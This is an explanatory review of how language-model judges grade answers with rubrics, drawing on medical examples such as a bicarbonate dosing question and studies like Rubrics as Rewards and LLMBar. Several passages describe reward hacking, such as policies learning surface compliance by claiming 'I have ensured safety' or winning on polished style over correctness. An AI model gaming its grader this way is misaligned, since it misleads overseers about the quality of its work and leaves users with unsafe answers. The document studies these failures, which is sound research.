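# Judge Capacity and Rubric Specificity: When Smaller Language-Model Judges Need Explicit Criteria

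## How a model grades an answer against a rubric

Developers of language models must grade very large numbers of answers, and no program can grade the answers to most open-ended questions. A script can check that a sum comes to 42 or that code passes its tests, but not whether advice to a patient is accurate and safe. Developers therefore use a second language model as the grader, called a judge or, often in papers on training, a verifier.

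Benchmark builders use judges' scores to rank models, so a judge's mistake puts a model in the wrong place in the ranking. Training teams use the scores as reward. The model in training, called the policy, writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge wrongly gives high scores to one kind of answer, the policy can learn to write that kind more often.

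Many teams give the judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for grading an answer. The judge usually marks each criterion as met or not met. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), the main advantage of a rubric is that people can read it and see which criteria an answer lost points on, whereas a single score from a model trained on human preferences is opaque.

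Grading is expensive at scale, so training teams are tempted to use small, cheap judges, even though they are weaker. In a medical training run by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 12,519 prompts and went through the prompts five times, producing about a million answers to grade. Whether a small judge is good enough may depend on how precisely the rubric describes a good answer.

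### What the judge receives and returns

The judge in that run received the user's prompt with any earlier conversation, the policy's answer, and the numbered criteria. For each criterion, it returned a short explanation and a true-or-false value. Under its instructions, a criterion with several parts was true only if all of them held. If a criterion listed examples after "such as" or "including", one example was enough. If it described a fault ("Is overly verbose"), it was true if the fault was present, regardless of the answer's overall quality.

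These instructions do not include the correct answer, so the judge must rely on the criteria and what it learned in training. The wording of the criteria therefore matters a great deal.

Rubric specificity means how precisely a rubric states what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain or avoid. At the most specific level, the judge sees a single criterion, such as "states a dose of about 150 units", and answers yes or no. At the next level, it sees a whole rubric that someone wrote for the prompt. The content is just as specific, but the judge has to keep several verdicts separate. This difference may matter little, since agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points when Mahmoud and colleagues had models grade each medical criterion in isolation.

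A generic rubric is the same for every prompt and much vaguer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one with four equally weighted criteria, which in short require an answer to be correct, complete, concise and useful in practice. The judge must work out what "complete" means for each question. Direct scoring uses no rubric. The judge sees the prompt and the answer, and rates overall quality from 1 ("very poor") to 10 ("excellent").

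### From verdicts to a score

With a rubric in hand, there are two ways to get to a single number. In explicit aggregation the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a fixed formula adds them up. Write w for the weight of a criterion, and let g be 1 if the judge says the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not. Desirable properties have positive weights and faults have negative ones. The reward R in Mahmoud and colleagues' version is then

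R = [ Σ w·g (over positive weights) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (over negative weights) ] / Σ |w| (over all criteria)

An answer earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets, and the absolute value of the weight of each negative criterion whose fault it avoids. Dividing the total by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights keeps the score R between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria does not count for more than one with seven.

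In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including its weights or importance labels, decides how to weigh the criteria, and returns one rating, for instance from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues, who named both methods, got their best overall results with implicit aggregation. They found fixed weighted sums somewhat brittle but easier to interpret, which matters a good deal for studying judge errors. A rating of 8 out of 10 doesn't show which criteria the judge thought the answer missed, so researchers can't use it to catch the judge crediting the wrong one.

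### The bicarbonate question

RaR-Medicine, the medical training set that Gunjal and colleagues released, contains about 20,000 questions with an average of 7.5 criteria each. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood). The reference answer starts from a standard formula, base deficit × body weight × 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). It then recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours, because correcting the whole deficit at once is risky.

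A hypothetical answer works through the formula to 780 mEq, uses the patient's data correctly, warns against rapid overcorrection and advises giving only part of the amount at first, but doesn't say what fraction. Here is how two hypothetical judges might score it on the dataset's seven criteria.

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Points from a careful judge | Points from a judge that matches on topic |
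|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why only partial correction comes first | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shows the calculation to 780 mEq, then notes the adjusted dose | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fault: does not mention the risk of rapid overcorrection | −1 | 1 | 1 |
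| Total out of 23 | | 18 (0.78) | 23 (1.00) |

The careful judge's score of 18 is slightly generous. The calculation criterion also mentions "the adjusted dose", and in the table "give only part of this" counts as noting it. A stricter judge would also withhold those 3 points and give 15/23, or 0.65. Judges can disagree about even a specific criterion when it combines two requirements in one sentence.

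The score also depends on the formula. *Rubrics as Rewards* prints a version that divides by the plain sum of the weights. With the −1 in the list, that sum is 21, so a faultless answer would score 22/21, which is more than full marks. In its own training runs, the team avoided this problem by phrasing faults positively ("The response avoids misinformation") and replacing the numbers with one weight per category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. With those weights, the answer without a dose would get 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81, so a careful judge's score hardly changes.

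The topic-matching judge gets one rubric line wrong. It credits the answer with a dosing recommendation because the answer discusses bicarbonate dosing, contains a figure in mEq and talks about what to do first, but the answer never states the dose. This is surface compliance, where an answer has features that usually go with meeting a criterion (topic words, length, format, a claim to have complied) without meeting it. A judge that marks an unmet criterion as met gives false credit. Mahmoud and colleagues list checking only the broad topic, and not the precise claim, among their judges' recurring errors. Shan and Shao describe the same weakness from the policy's side, with the example of a model that writes "I have ensured safety" without doing any of the work to ensure it.

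If the generic rubric replaces the seven criteria, the relevant criterion is that the response "fully answers all essential parts of the question". A strong judge might well detect that the question was "how much?" and that the answer has no usable number for the first four hours. But it has to do so unaided, and the 780 mEq in the text makes the omission easy to miss. If the judge marks the criterion as met, the answer can get 4 out of 4, and the bare verdict doesn't show whether the judge checked for the dose. Direct scoring makes the omission even harder to see, because a long, careful and mostly correct answer would naturally get an 8 with or without the dose.

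A judge can overlook a missing dose because the criterion gives too little detail, which a more specific criterion might fix. It can also misapply a criterion that states the exact dose, and in that case specificity has already failed to prevent the error. None of the seven criteria covers false statements elsewhere in the answer, so neither a better judge nor stricter grading would address those. An answer could meet all seven, invent a drug interaction, and still earn 1.00 from a judge that applied the rubric perfectly.

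### What training does with the score

Both *Rubrics as Rewards* and the later study of reward hacking trained their policies with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO in four steps. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the judge scores each answer. The algorithm then calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Finally, it adjusts the policy to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

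Only score differences within the group affect the advantages. Suppose four answers to the bicarbonate question are equally good except that two of them leave out the dose. The careful judge scores them 1.00, 1.00, 0.78 and 0.78, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the policy learns to state the dose. The topic-matching judge scores all four 1.00, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from this prompt.

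A policy's incentive to satisfy a criterion is the credit it gets for meeting the criterion minus the credit it gets for missing it. If a judge credits 90% of the answers that state the dose and 10% of those that don't, the incentive is 0.80 times the criterion's share of the total weight. Rad and colleagues derive the same quantity for GRPO in the simplest case, where the whole reward is one yes-or-no verdict. The expected difference in advantage between good and bad answers is then the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In their model, the policy improves when this difference is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. Credit that every answer receives equally has no effect, because it disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group average (Gupta and Joshi, 2026, *Checking the Checkers*).

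This is why training a model on grades from two equally accurate judges can produce very different results. The invented figures below show how often each judge would mark the dose criterion as met for three kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | Judge with random errors | Judge that matches on topic |
|---|---|---|
| States the dose | 90% | 98% |
| Discusses dosing, gives no dose | 10% | 88% |
| Does not discuss dosing | 10% | 5% |

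Suppose an auditor tests both judges on 100 answers, of which 80 state the dose, 10 only discuss dosing and 10 do neither. The random judge will be right about 90 times and the topic judge about 89, so a benchmark of judges would show almost no difference between them.

The two judges give the policy very different incentives. The random judge gives an answer that already discusses dosing 80 more points of expected credit for adding the correct dose, and nothing for discussing dosing without a figure. The topic judge gives only 10 points for adding the correct dose but 83 for discussing dosing vaguely, which is much easier because the policy doesn't have to know the dose. A policy that starts out ignoring dosing will quickly learn to discuss it, but then gains little by adding the correct dose. The auditor's figure would also go out of date, because the kind of answer the topic judge misgrades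 becomes more common during training.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define the distinction formally. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on something else in the answer, such as a keyword. In their arithmetic experiments, moderate random errors mostly slowed learning, while systematic false credit could stall the policy or ruin it. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, likewise saw only small average losses from moderate random errors when training on programming problems, though their confidence intervals do not rule out larger ones. They chose programming partly because a set of unit tests resembles a set of rubric criteria.

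Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, conclude that false credit does the most damage when the policy can find and reproduce whatever triggers it. Otherwise, the effects are closer to those of noise. With surface compliance, the trigger is easy to find because it is simply writing about the right topic, which any half-trained policy does anyway.

### Capacity is not size, and specificity is not length

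Judge capacity means how well a judge can verify a stated criterion. It is tempting to read it off the parameter count, and that doesn't work. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with a reference panel, a group of stronger judges that checks the training judge and takes no part in training. On medical criteria GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, agreed with the panel's majority on 90.4% of verdicts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about 30 billion, managed 61.9%, and nearly all of its errors were false credit. GPT-OSS-120B has about six times the parameters of its smaller sibling and agreed only 1.7 points more often. Model generation, reasoning and training all contribute to capacity alongside size. So does the subject matter: GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical verdicts but 75.8% of scientific ones.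 (The panel consists of language models too, so these figures measure agreement with better judges and not with the truth.)

Specificity is also distinct from length. Shan and Shao give an example from EvoLM, a system that rewrites its rubrics as the policy improves. An early criterion reads "Ensure mathematical accuracy", and a later one reads "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48". The later criterion is only a few words longer, but it lets the judge check the answer by reading instead of solving the problem. Adding twenty criteria like the early one would make the rubric far longer without giving the judge any more information about this prompt. Extra length can even hurt. The bicarbonate criterion requires both a calculation and an adjusted dose, so a judge may give full credit to an answer that includes only one.

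Shan and Shao cautiously suggest, based on the EvoLM work, that smaller evaluators may need more precise rubrics, while larger ones can work with coarser ones. This is plausible, because a weak judge that cannot work out the right dose might still recognise "150 mEq" when the criterion names it. But naming the dose only helps if the judge compares the answer with the criterion. The topic-matching judge wrongly gave the 5 points even though the criterion stated the figure.

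## What judges reward when the criteria are broad

Many judges work from criteria much less specific than one that names the dose. Their instructions may be only to pick the better of two answers, or to rate "correctness" with no hint of what the correct answer is, so they have to supply their own standard. They may default to text that reads well, or consider every criterion but let one or two decide the verdict. They may also be unable to check the content at all and rely on surface features instead.

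Four studies are relevant here. Three date from 2023 and 2024 and tested models that developers have since replaced, so their accuracy figures are out of date, but their test designs still help separate these explanations.

### Obedient answers against polished ones

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer follows the user's instruction and the other deviates from it. The team cleaned up 100 "natural" pairs from existing datasets and constructed 319 adversarial pairs in which the deviating answer tends to look better.

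In 134 of the adversarial pairs, one response is a weak model's answer to the given instruction, and the other is a better-written answer to a similar but different instruction from the same dataset. For example, one instruction is to find the surface area of a cube with side 4. The correct response is just "96", while the other is a tidy paragraph that gives the general formula, 6s², but never calculates the number.

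The team then had four ChatGPT-based judges compare each candidate pair in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. People find the surviving pairs easy; two expert annotators agreed on 57 of 60. The table shows each judge's accuracy as a percentage, where guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Natural pairs, plain prompt | Adversarial, plain prompt | Adversarial, general rules | Adversarial, rules and the judge's own questions | Adversarial, rules, questions and the judge's own answer |
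|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 73.1 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 | 66.1 | 69.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 77.0 | 32.6 | 37.1 | 38.3 | 43.4 |
| ChatGPT | 79.0 | 32.0 | 30.6 | 37.3 | 38.9 |

With the plain prompt, ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-70B chose the deviating answer about two times in three, which suggests they preferred it rather than choosing at random. The filter partly explains ChatGPT's result, because it kept the pairs that ChatGPT-based judges got wrong. LLaMA-2-70B did just as badly, although it was not used in the filtering.

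Under the plain prompt, the judge only has to pick the better output for the instruction. The general rules add an order of priority: first whether the output carries out the instruction precisely, then helpfulness, accuracy, detail and so on. Adding them raised GPT-4's score by almost 8 points but did not improve ChatGPT's. In the next condition, the judge first writes up to three questions about the particular instruction, such as whether an output gives exactly three health tips, and then uses them to compare the answers. This is the closest condition to a specific rubric, and ChatGPT gained the most from it, 6.7 points over the rules alone, compared with about 1 point for each of the other judges. ChatGPT still scored well below chance, but it had to write its own questions, so the criteria also came from a weak judge.

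The better judges scored lower when asked for a short explanation before the verdict. With the rules in place, GPT-4 fell from 80.8% to 76.6% and PaLM 2 from 65.2% to 55.1%, while the two weaker judges gained 2 or 3 points. Zeng and colleagues observed that the explanations often showed an even stronger preference for the polished answer.

### Five named criteria and one verdict

One possible fix is to name the qualities that matter. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Style Outweighs Substance*, using Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that ranks chat models on 500 questions. Its judge compares each model's answer with one from an early GPT-4 on a five-point scale, and the model's score is its win rate. The team had the judge also state a preference on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, without telling it how to weigh them. They scored several GPT models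 and various fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B this way, and measured how closely the scores on each criterion followed the overall scores.

Averaged over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, the overall score correlated most strongly with style (0.999) and completeness (0.963), followed by correctness (0.881), safety (0.727) and conciseness (0.114). One 8-billion-parameter fine-tune ranked above GPT-4. Feuer and colleagues attribute this to its verbose, didactic and blandly polite answers to every prompt, and call it "stylistic reward hacking", although here the judge only ranked models and supplied no reward.

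The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The same judge produced all six scores, so its score for "style", the vaguest of the five headings, may just repeat its overall impression. Good models also tend to be good at several things, which would make the scores correlate anyway.

A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the answers. The team added one kind of flaw at a time to all the answers from the top-scoring fine-tune and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. A sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96%, and heavy compression lowered it by 63%. Changing one important fact, for instance from "always" to "never", reduced the score by 13%, and bland, repetitive wording reduced it by 8%. The comparison is a bit unfair, since sarcasm runs through a whole answer and a wrong fact may occupy one sentence. But the judge had explicit instructions to consider correctness, and 13%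 is a small penalty for reversing an answer's main claim. The results don't show whether the judge missed the error or detected it and gave it little weight.

A model's score from such a judge can also rise while its knowledge falls. Feuer and colleagues compared one fine-tuned model before and after training on preference data. Its Arena-Hard-Auto score rose from 18.0 to 40.8. On tests with known answers, its instruction following rose by 1.9 points and its safety by 5.0, while its world knowledge fell by 1.8.

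### How much do detailed instructions add?

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) compared three increasingly detailed judging prompts with a baseline that used no instructions. The baseline was perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. Text with low perplexity resembles what the model would have written itself. The first prompt asks for a general quality score from 1 to 5, the second adds the name of a criterion, and the third adds a definition of the criterion and a description of each score. For the "logicality" of a story, these descriptions range from "full of absurd things" to full agreement with common sense.

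The team measured how well each method's scores correlated with human ratings across eight datasets and 34 criteria. Moving from the criterion's name to the full description raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.352 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.259 to 0.311 for Mistral, another small model. Llama-3-70B improved less (0.349 to 0.367), and GPT-4 Turbo barely changed (0.468 to 0.469). These results roughly fit the idea that weaker judges need more explicit criteria, but Phi-3-Medium's correlation fell from 0.367 to 0.334. Even with the full description, the small judges correlated less well with human ratings than GPT-4 Turbo did with the vaguest prompt (0.414).

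More detailed prompts helped most when the criterion was unusual or the task was complex. The average correlation rose from 0.193 with the general prompt to 0.340 with the full description on a set of machine-written stories, and from 0.294 to 0.392 on step-by-step reasoning problems. On news summaries it rose only from 0.345 to 0.376, and perplexity did better than any of the prompts, at 0.408.

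For criteria about text quality, perplexity averaged 0.51 and prompting 0.44. The gap was widest for readability, where perplexity reached 0.731 and prompting with the full description reached 0.341. Prompting did better on naturalness, at 0.466 against 0.274.

The results suggest that, for many common criteria, a longer description gives a judge little new information. They don't establish that judges only reward predictable text, because they compare perplexity and prompted scores with human ratings but not with each other. If judges rewarded only predictability, their readability scores should have matched human ratings about as well as perplexity did, but the match was much weaker.

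### A floor under small judges

By 2025, developers could use small models trained to reason at length before answering. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with this "thinking" mode on and off. The judges picked the better answer in each pair from the RewardBench benchmark, whose hard chat questions include LLMBar's pairs, and saw every pair in both orders.

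In one condition, a judge without thinking also received a rubric. Each subset of the benchmark had a single rubric, so no rubric described the right answer to a particular question, but some identified the type of error to look for. For the LLMBar pairs built from neighbouring instructions, the judge was instructed to penalise an answer that solves a similar task instead of the one set. Accuracy is again in percent.

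| Judge and subset | Plain prompt | With rubric | With thinking, no rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, hard chat | 44.5 | 44.7 | 46.6 |
| 1.7B, hard chat | 46.6 | 49.7 | 60.1 |
| 4B, hard chat | 60.1 | 68.9 | 78.8 |
| 0.6B, safety | 47.8 | 44.0 | 48.1 |
| 1.7B, safety | 71.6 | 84.5 | 71.7 |
| 4B, safety | 84.2 | 95.3 | 87.7 |

On hard chat questions, the rubric helped the largest model most (8.8 points), the middle one a little (3.1 points) and the smallest hardly at all. Weaker judges therefore don't always gain more from explicit criteria, and a judge apparently needs some capacity before it can use a rubric.

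Safety was the only category where a rubric beat thinking. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that judging safety means applying a policy, and their rubrics specify what a proper refusal contains and which faults to penalise. They write that this advantage holds across model sizes, but in their own figures the 0.6B model loses almost 4 points with the rubric.

The researchers call the 0.6B result a capability threshold because that model stayed below 50% on both subsets in all the conditions above. The threshold is slightly less firm than that suggests, since seven worked examples in the prompt raised the model's accuracy to 58.0% on safety, though only to 48.4% on hard chat. Formatting failures also contributed to its low scores. With a rubric, the model failed to state its verdict in the required form on 10.2% of hard chat pairs, compared with 3.6% without one. If those failures were counted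 as errors, its readable verdicts with a rubric were right almost exactly half the time.

That could mean the model was guessing, or that it judged the straightforward pairs correctly and chose polished but worse answers in the others, since the hard chat set contains both kinds of pair. The overall figure can't distinguish these explanations, which would need different remedies.

The bias tests covered only the 4B model, without a rubric. In the most relevant test, another model padded the worse answer. The judge's verdicts held up 73.9% of the time without thinking and 83.5% with it. On hard chat questions alone, they held up 59.5% and 71.9% of the time, so length still often swayed even the thinking judge. The thinking judge was also steadier on average when the order of the answers changed (91.3% against 83.4%) or when the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one of them (91.8%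 against 86.6%).

These results qualify the 2023 finding that asking GPT-4 for an explanation made it a worse judge. A brief explanation on request is different from reasoning a model has learned in training, although no one compared the two on the same judge here. Thinking also adds fairly little computation. On hard chat questions, the 4B judge used 1.87 times as much computation with thinking as with the plain prompt, and 1.34 times as much with the rubric. The study reports no result for a thinking judge with a rubric, a combination many developers would want to know about.

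### Default, reweighting or inability

Some smaller tests in the LLMBar study help separate the explanations. In one set, the instruction deliberately asks for an unhelpful answer. With the general rules in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly chose the unhelpful answer 97.5% of the time. ChatGPT did so 20.3% of the time, on pairs that the filter had again selected against it, and LLaMA-2-70B only 5.9%. A judge that couldn't tell the two answers apart would score about 50%, so LLaMA-2-70B evidently could, and it nearly always chose the helpful answer that the user had not asked for. This is good evidence of a default preference, though the preference seems to be for generally good answers rather than for fluency in particular.

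Some judges can't check sums in base 9, while others can but don't. With the same rules, GPT-4 chose the correct sum only 21.3% of the time. When it first wrote its own questions and its own answer, it reached 93.5%, so it had been able to check the sums but hadn't done so. ChatGPT reversed its verdict every time the two answers swapped places, which means it was choosing only by position. With the extra steps, it chose the correct sum 46.3% of the time.

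*Evaluating the Evaluator* reports a similar result for logical correctness. GPT-4's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.68, against 0.34 for Llama-3-70B and 0.33 for Phi-3. GPT-4 gave wrong solutions low scores, while the other judges mostly rated them "very good". Murugadoss and colleagues suspect that a judge must be able to solve such a task before it can grade it.

If so, a weak judge should gain more from seeing a correct answer than from general advice on grading, and on the whole it does. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the 1.7B Qwen3 judge from 65.8% to 74.4% and the 4B judge from 77.1% to 85.7%. With the rubric instead, they scored 63.4% and 78.5%. The 0.6B judge stayed near 50% with either. Zeng and colleagues tested Prometheus, a 13B model that specialises in grading, on the adversarial pairs. It scored 47.7% with a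 broad rubric on following instructions, and a reference answer from GPT-4 raised that to 59.7%.

Implicit reweighting has the least support. The results with planted flaws are consistent with it, but demonstrating it would require cases where the judge marks an answer as incorrect and still prefers it overall. Judges that assess one explicit criterion at a time, as in some later experiments, cannot reweight criteria, so any false credit they give must have another cause.

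None of the four studies gave a weak judge a rubric that someone more capable had written for the individual question. The LLMBar questions were specific, but the judge wrote them itself. The other rubrics covered whole datasets or subsets. A reference answer comes closer to such a rubric because it contains the missing content, but the judge still has to work out which parts matter.

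## Does a rubric help small judges most? The Rubrics as Rewards experiments

The claim that rubrics help small judges most usually traces back to *Rubrics as Rewards*, the Scale AI paper behind the bicarbonate question. Unlike the weak judges in the earlier studies, its judges had criteria that a more capable model had written for each question, usually with a good answer to refer to. Gunjal and colleagues released the paper in July 2025 and later revised it. In the abstract of the version that appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, they still write that rubrics give "better alignment for smaller judges" and make performance vary less with judge size.

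Two experiments support the claim that rubrics help small judges most. In the first, judges of several sizes had to tell good answers from worse ones. In the second, which supports the claim much less clearly, the team trained policies against four different judges and compared the policies.

### Approved answers and spoiled copies

HealthBench is an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, for which physicians wrote about 48,000 grading criteria. Most conversations also come with a clinician-approved reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 of these answers (4,203 in the paper's first version) and had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, write a worse copy of each.

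The instructions to o3 suggested ways to make an answer worse, such as deleting a dose or a safety warning, replacing specific advice with generalities, adding outdated medical information, jumbling the order of the content or making the tone dismissive. The copy still had to look like a reasonable attempt. According to the first version of the paper, the team then screened the copies by hand and kept only those that were objectively worse.

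Each judge rated the two answers separately from 1 to 10, and got the pair right if it gave the approved answer the higher rating. It did this with no rubric, with a rubric that a model had written from a reference answer, and with a rubric that a model had written without one. Every judge did better with the reference-based rubric than with no rubric. The smaller judges gained most, which brought them closer to the larger ones. Rubrics written without a reference answer also beat no rubric, but by less.

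This is the best evidence for the claim, though the test favours rubrics in a few ways. One is that it counts ties as failures, so a small judge that gives an 8 to almost every competent answer fails most pairs without ever preferring the worse answer. A rubric could raise that judge's accuracy a lot just by spreading out its ratings. This would help in training, because GRPO learns only from differences between answers' scores, but it is a smaller improvement than enabling the judge to detect errors it previously missed.

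The test is also somewhat circular. HealthBench has one approved answer per conversation, so the rubric is presumably based on the same answer that the judge is supposed to prefer. The rubric lists things that answer contains, and o3 creates the bad answer by removing some of them. If o3 deletes a dose and the rubric names it, even a weak judge has a fair chance of noticing. Answers from a policy may instead recommend a different treatment that is just as good, or make a mistake unrelated to the reference answer. The rubrics written without a reference answer avoid this problem, so their smaller advantage is probably a better estimate of how much a rubric helps.

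Gunjal and colleagues also didn't ask people which answer they preferred. They call their measure alignment with human preferences, but they decided which answer counted as preferred by how they made each pair. This is reasonable when one answer is a damaged copy of the other, but it gives little evidence of how well a judge chooses between two decent answers with different strengths.

Some of the spoiled copies are good tests of surface compliance. An answer that replaces specific advice with vague advice still covers the right topics, so a judge that matches on topic should rate it as highly as the original. But the accuracy figure combines these pairs with pairs where o3 changed the tone or the structure, so a small judge could become more accurate overall and still credit vague answers as often as before.

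The paper is also inconsistent about which conversations the team used. According to the results section, the answers came from HealthBench-1k, a subset of 1,000 conversations that the team held back for evaluation, but according to an appendix, the team excluded those conversations. This inconsistency probably doesn't affect the conclusion.

### Policies from four training judges

For the training test, the team took Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained it with GRPO on medical questions. The training judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, either with a model-written rubric for the question or with no rubric. The table gives the score of each trained policy in percent. (One sentence in the paper calls these figures "judge accuracy", but the discussion treats them as the quality of the policies, which is the reading that makes sense.)

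| Training judge | Policy score, direct scoring | Policy score, with rubric | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0 | 26.7 | 4.7 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9 | 25.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4 | 26.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3 | 27.9 | 2.6 |

The smallest judge gained most from a rubric, but the gains did not shrink steadily as judges got larger. The 14B judge gained nothing, and the 32B judge gained slightly. GPT-4o-mini had the second-largest gain. OpenAI hasn't published its size, so we can't rank it by size, but the policy trained with it as the judge got the highest score with a rubric. If rubrics mainly made up for a lack of capacity, the 14B judge should have benefited more than GPT-4o-mini.

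Gunjal and colleagues also point out that the scores lie closer together with rubrics. The range across the four judges narrows only slightly, from 3.4 points (22.0 to 25.4) to 2.9 points (25.0 to 27.9), and this narrowing depends entirely on the 7B judge. Without that judge, rubrics widen the range from 0.5 points under direct scoring to 2.9. Among the three Qwen judges alone, however, the range halves from 3.4 to 1.7 points. Four judges are too few to support a claim about variance when leaving out the smallest one reverses the result.

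So the case that rubrics help small judges most depends on the first row, particularly the 7B judge's direct score of 22.0. The table has no error bars. The gain is the rubric score minus the direct score, so if the 7B judge's direct run was unlucky, that would both lower the 22.0 and raise the gain of 4.7. For this reason alone, the judge with the lowest direct score will tend to show the largest gain.

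Another experiment from the first version of the paper suggests how large the chance differences might be. Rubrics written by a 7B Qwen model produced a slightly better policy than rubrics written by a 32B one (31.9% against 31.1%). If the larger model does not write worse rubrics, a difference of 0.8 points is within the noise. By that rough standard, the gains for the 14B and 32B judges are indistinguishable from zero, and the 4.7-point gain is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. Only repeated training runs could settle this.

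The gain from using a rubric also depends on the training set-up. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gain in the table is 2.6 points. In a summary on Scale's website, Gunjal and colleagues report 24.9% for direct scoring and 31.9% for the best rubric method, a gain of 7 points. When they trained on HealthBench's own conversations, the gain was 12 points. These differences between set-ups are larger than most of the differences between judges, so a ranking of judges from one set-up might not hold in another.

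GPT-4o-mini also did the final grading. A policy trained against GPT-4o-mini can learn to write whatever that model wrongly credits, and then score too high on the test for the same reason. This may have inflated the bottom row of the table, especially the score with the rubric, because the test consists of rubric criteria. The Qwen rows are less exposed to this problem, although models from different developers can share weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues, a team that includes Gunjal, later guarded against it by using a reference panel of three judges from different model families.

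The 7B result is plausible despite these doubts. The policy in this experiment is also a 7B Qwen model, so under direct scoring the judge probably had little more medical knowledge to draw on than the policy did. The rubric gave the judge criteria from a stronger model, which could help a good deal, and in more than one way.

### Knowledge, direction and relief

A rubric may give a judge the answer. The instructions for writing these rubrics require criteria that a non-expert can check without looking anything up. One example criterion is that the answer "identifies non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive modality for ureteric stones" (stones in the tube between kidney and bladder). A judge that couldn't pick the best scan itself can still check whether the answer names this one.

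A rubric may also direct the judge's attention. GPT-4's trouble with base-9 sums in the LLMBar tests was a problem of attention, because it could check the sums but usually didn't. A modern judge already has the medical knowledge behind a criterion such as "mentions when to seek emergency care", but the criterion makes it look for something it might otherwise skip.

The remaining possibility is that a rubric helps because the judge no longer has to weigh everything at once. If the judge answers yes or no on each criterion and a formula combines the answers, it never has to decide whether a friendly tone makes up for a missing warning.

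These explanations lead to different advice. If small judges lack knowledge, the rubric's author must know the answer. If they lack direction, a model no better than the judge could write the rubric. If they are overloaded, splitting up the grading might be enough, even with fairly plain criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 held-out ones, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Two of the policies had a judge without a rubric, and in one of these cases the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer. Two others had a judge with a rubric, written by a model that had the reference answer in one case but not in the other. The scores are in percent.

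| | No rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Without a reference answer | 23.9 | 32.0 |
| With a reference answer | 31.7 | 35.9 |

Adding either a reference answer or a rubric to direct scoring raises the score by about 8 points. Using both raises it by 12, so their benefits overlap. The 3.9-point difference between the two rubrics is the clearest sign that knowledge matters, because only the information available to the rubric writer differs. The 4.2-point difference between the two entries in the bottom row suggests that a list of criteria is easier to use than the reference answer.

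The team also trained a policy with the physicians' own rubrics. It scored 34.8%, about the same as the policy trained with model-written rubrics based on a reference answer, even though the test also uses physician-written criteria. A policy trained without a judge to imitate the expert answers scored 20.4%.

Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperforms direct scoring against a reference answer. The figures don't support this, since 32.0% and 31.7% are practically equal.

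The most informative result is in the first version of the paper, which compared rubrics that several models wrote without a reference answer. GPT-4o's rubrics led to the best policy, at 34.2%. Rubrics from GPT-4o-mini and the 72B Qwen model both led to 32.7%, those from o3-mini to 32.4%, and those from the 7B and 32B Qwen models to the 31.9% and 31.1% already mentioned. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in these runs, so its own rubrics contained no medical knowledge it didn't already have, yet the policy scored 8.8 points higher than with direct scoring. The 7B model presumably knew less than the judge, and its rubrics still added 8 points.

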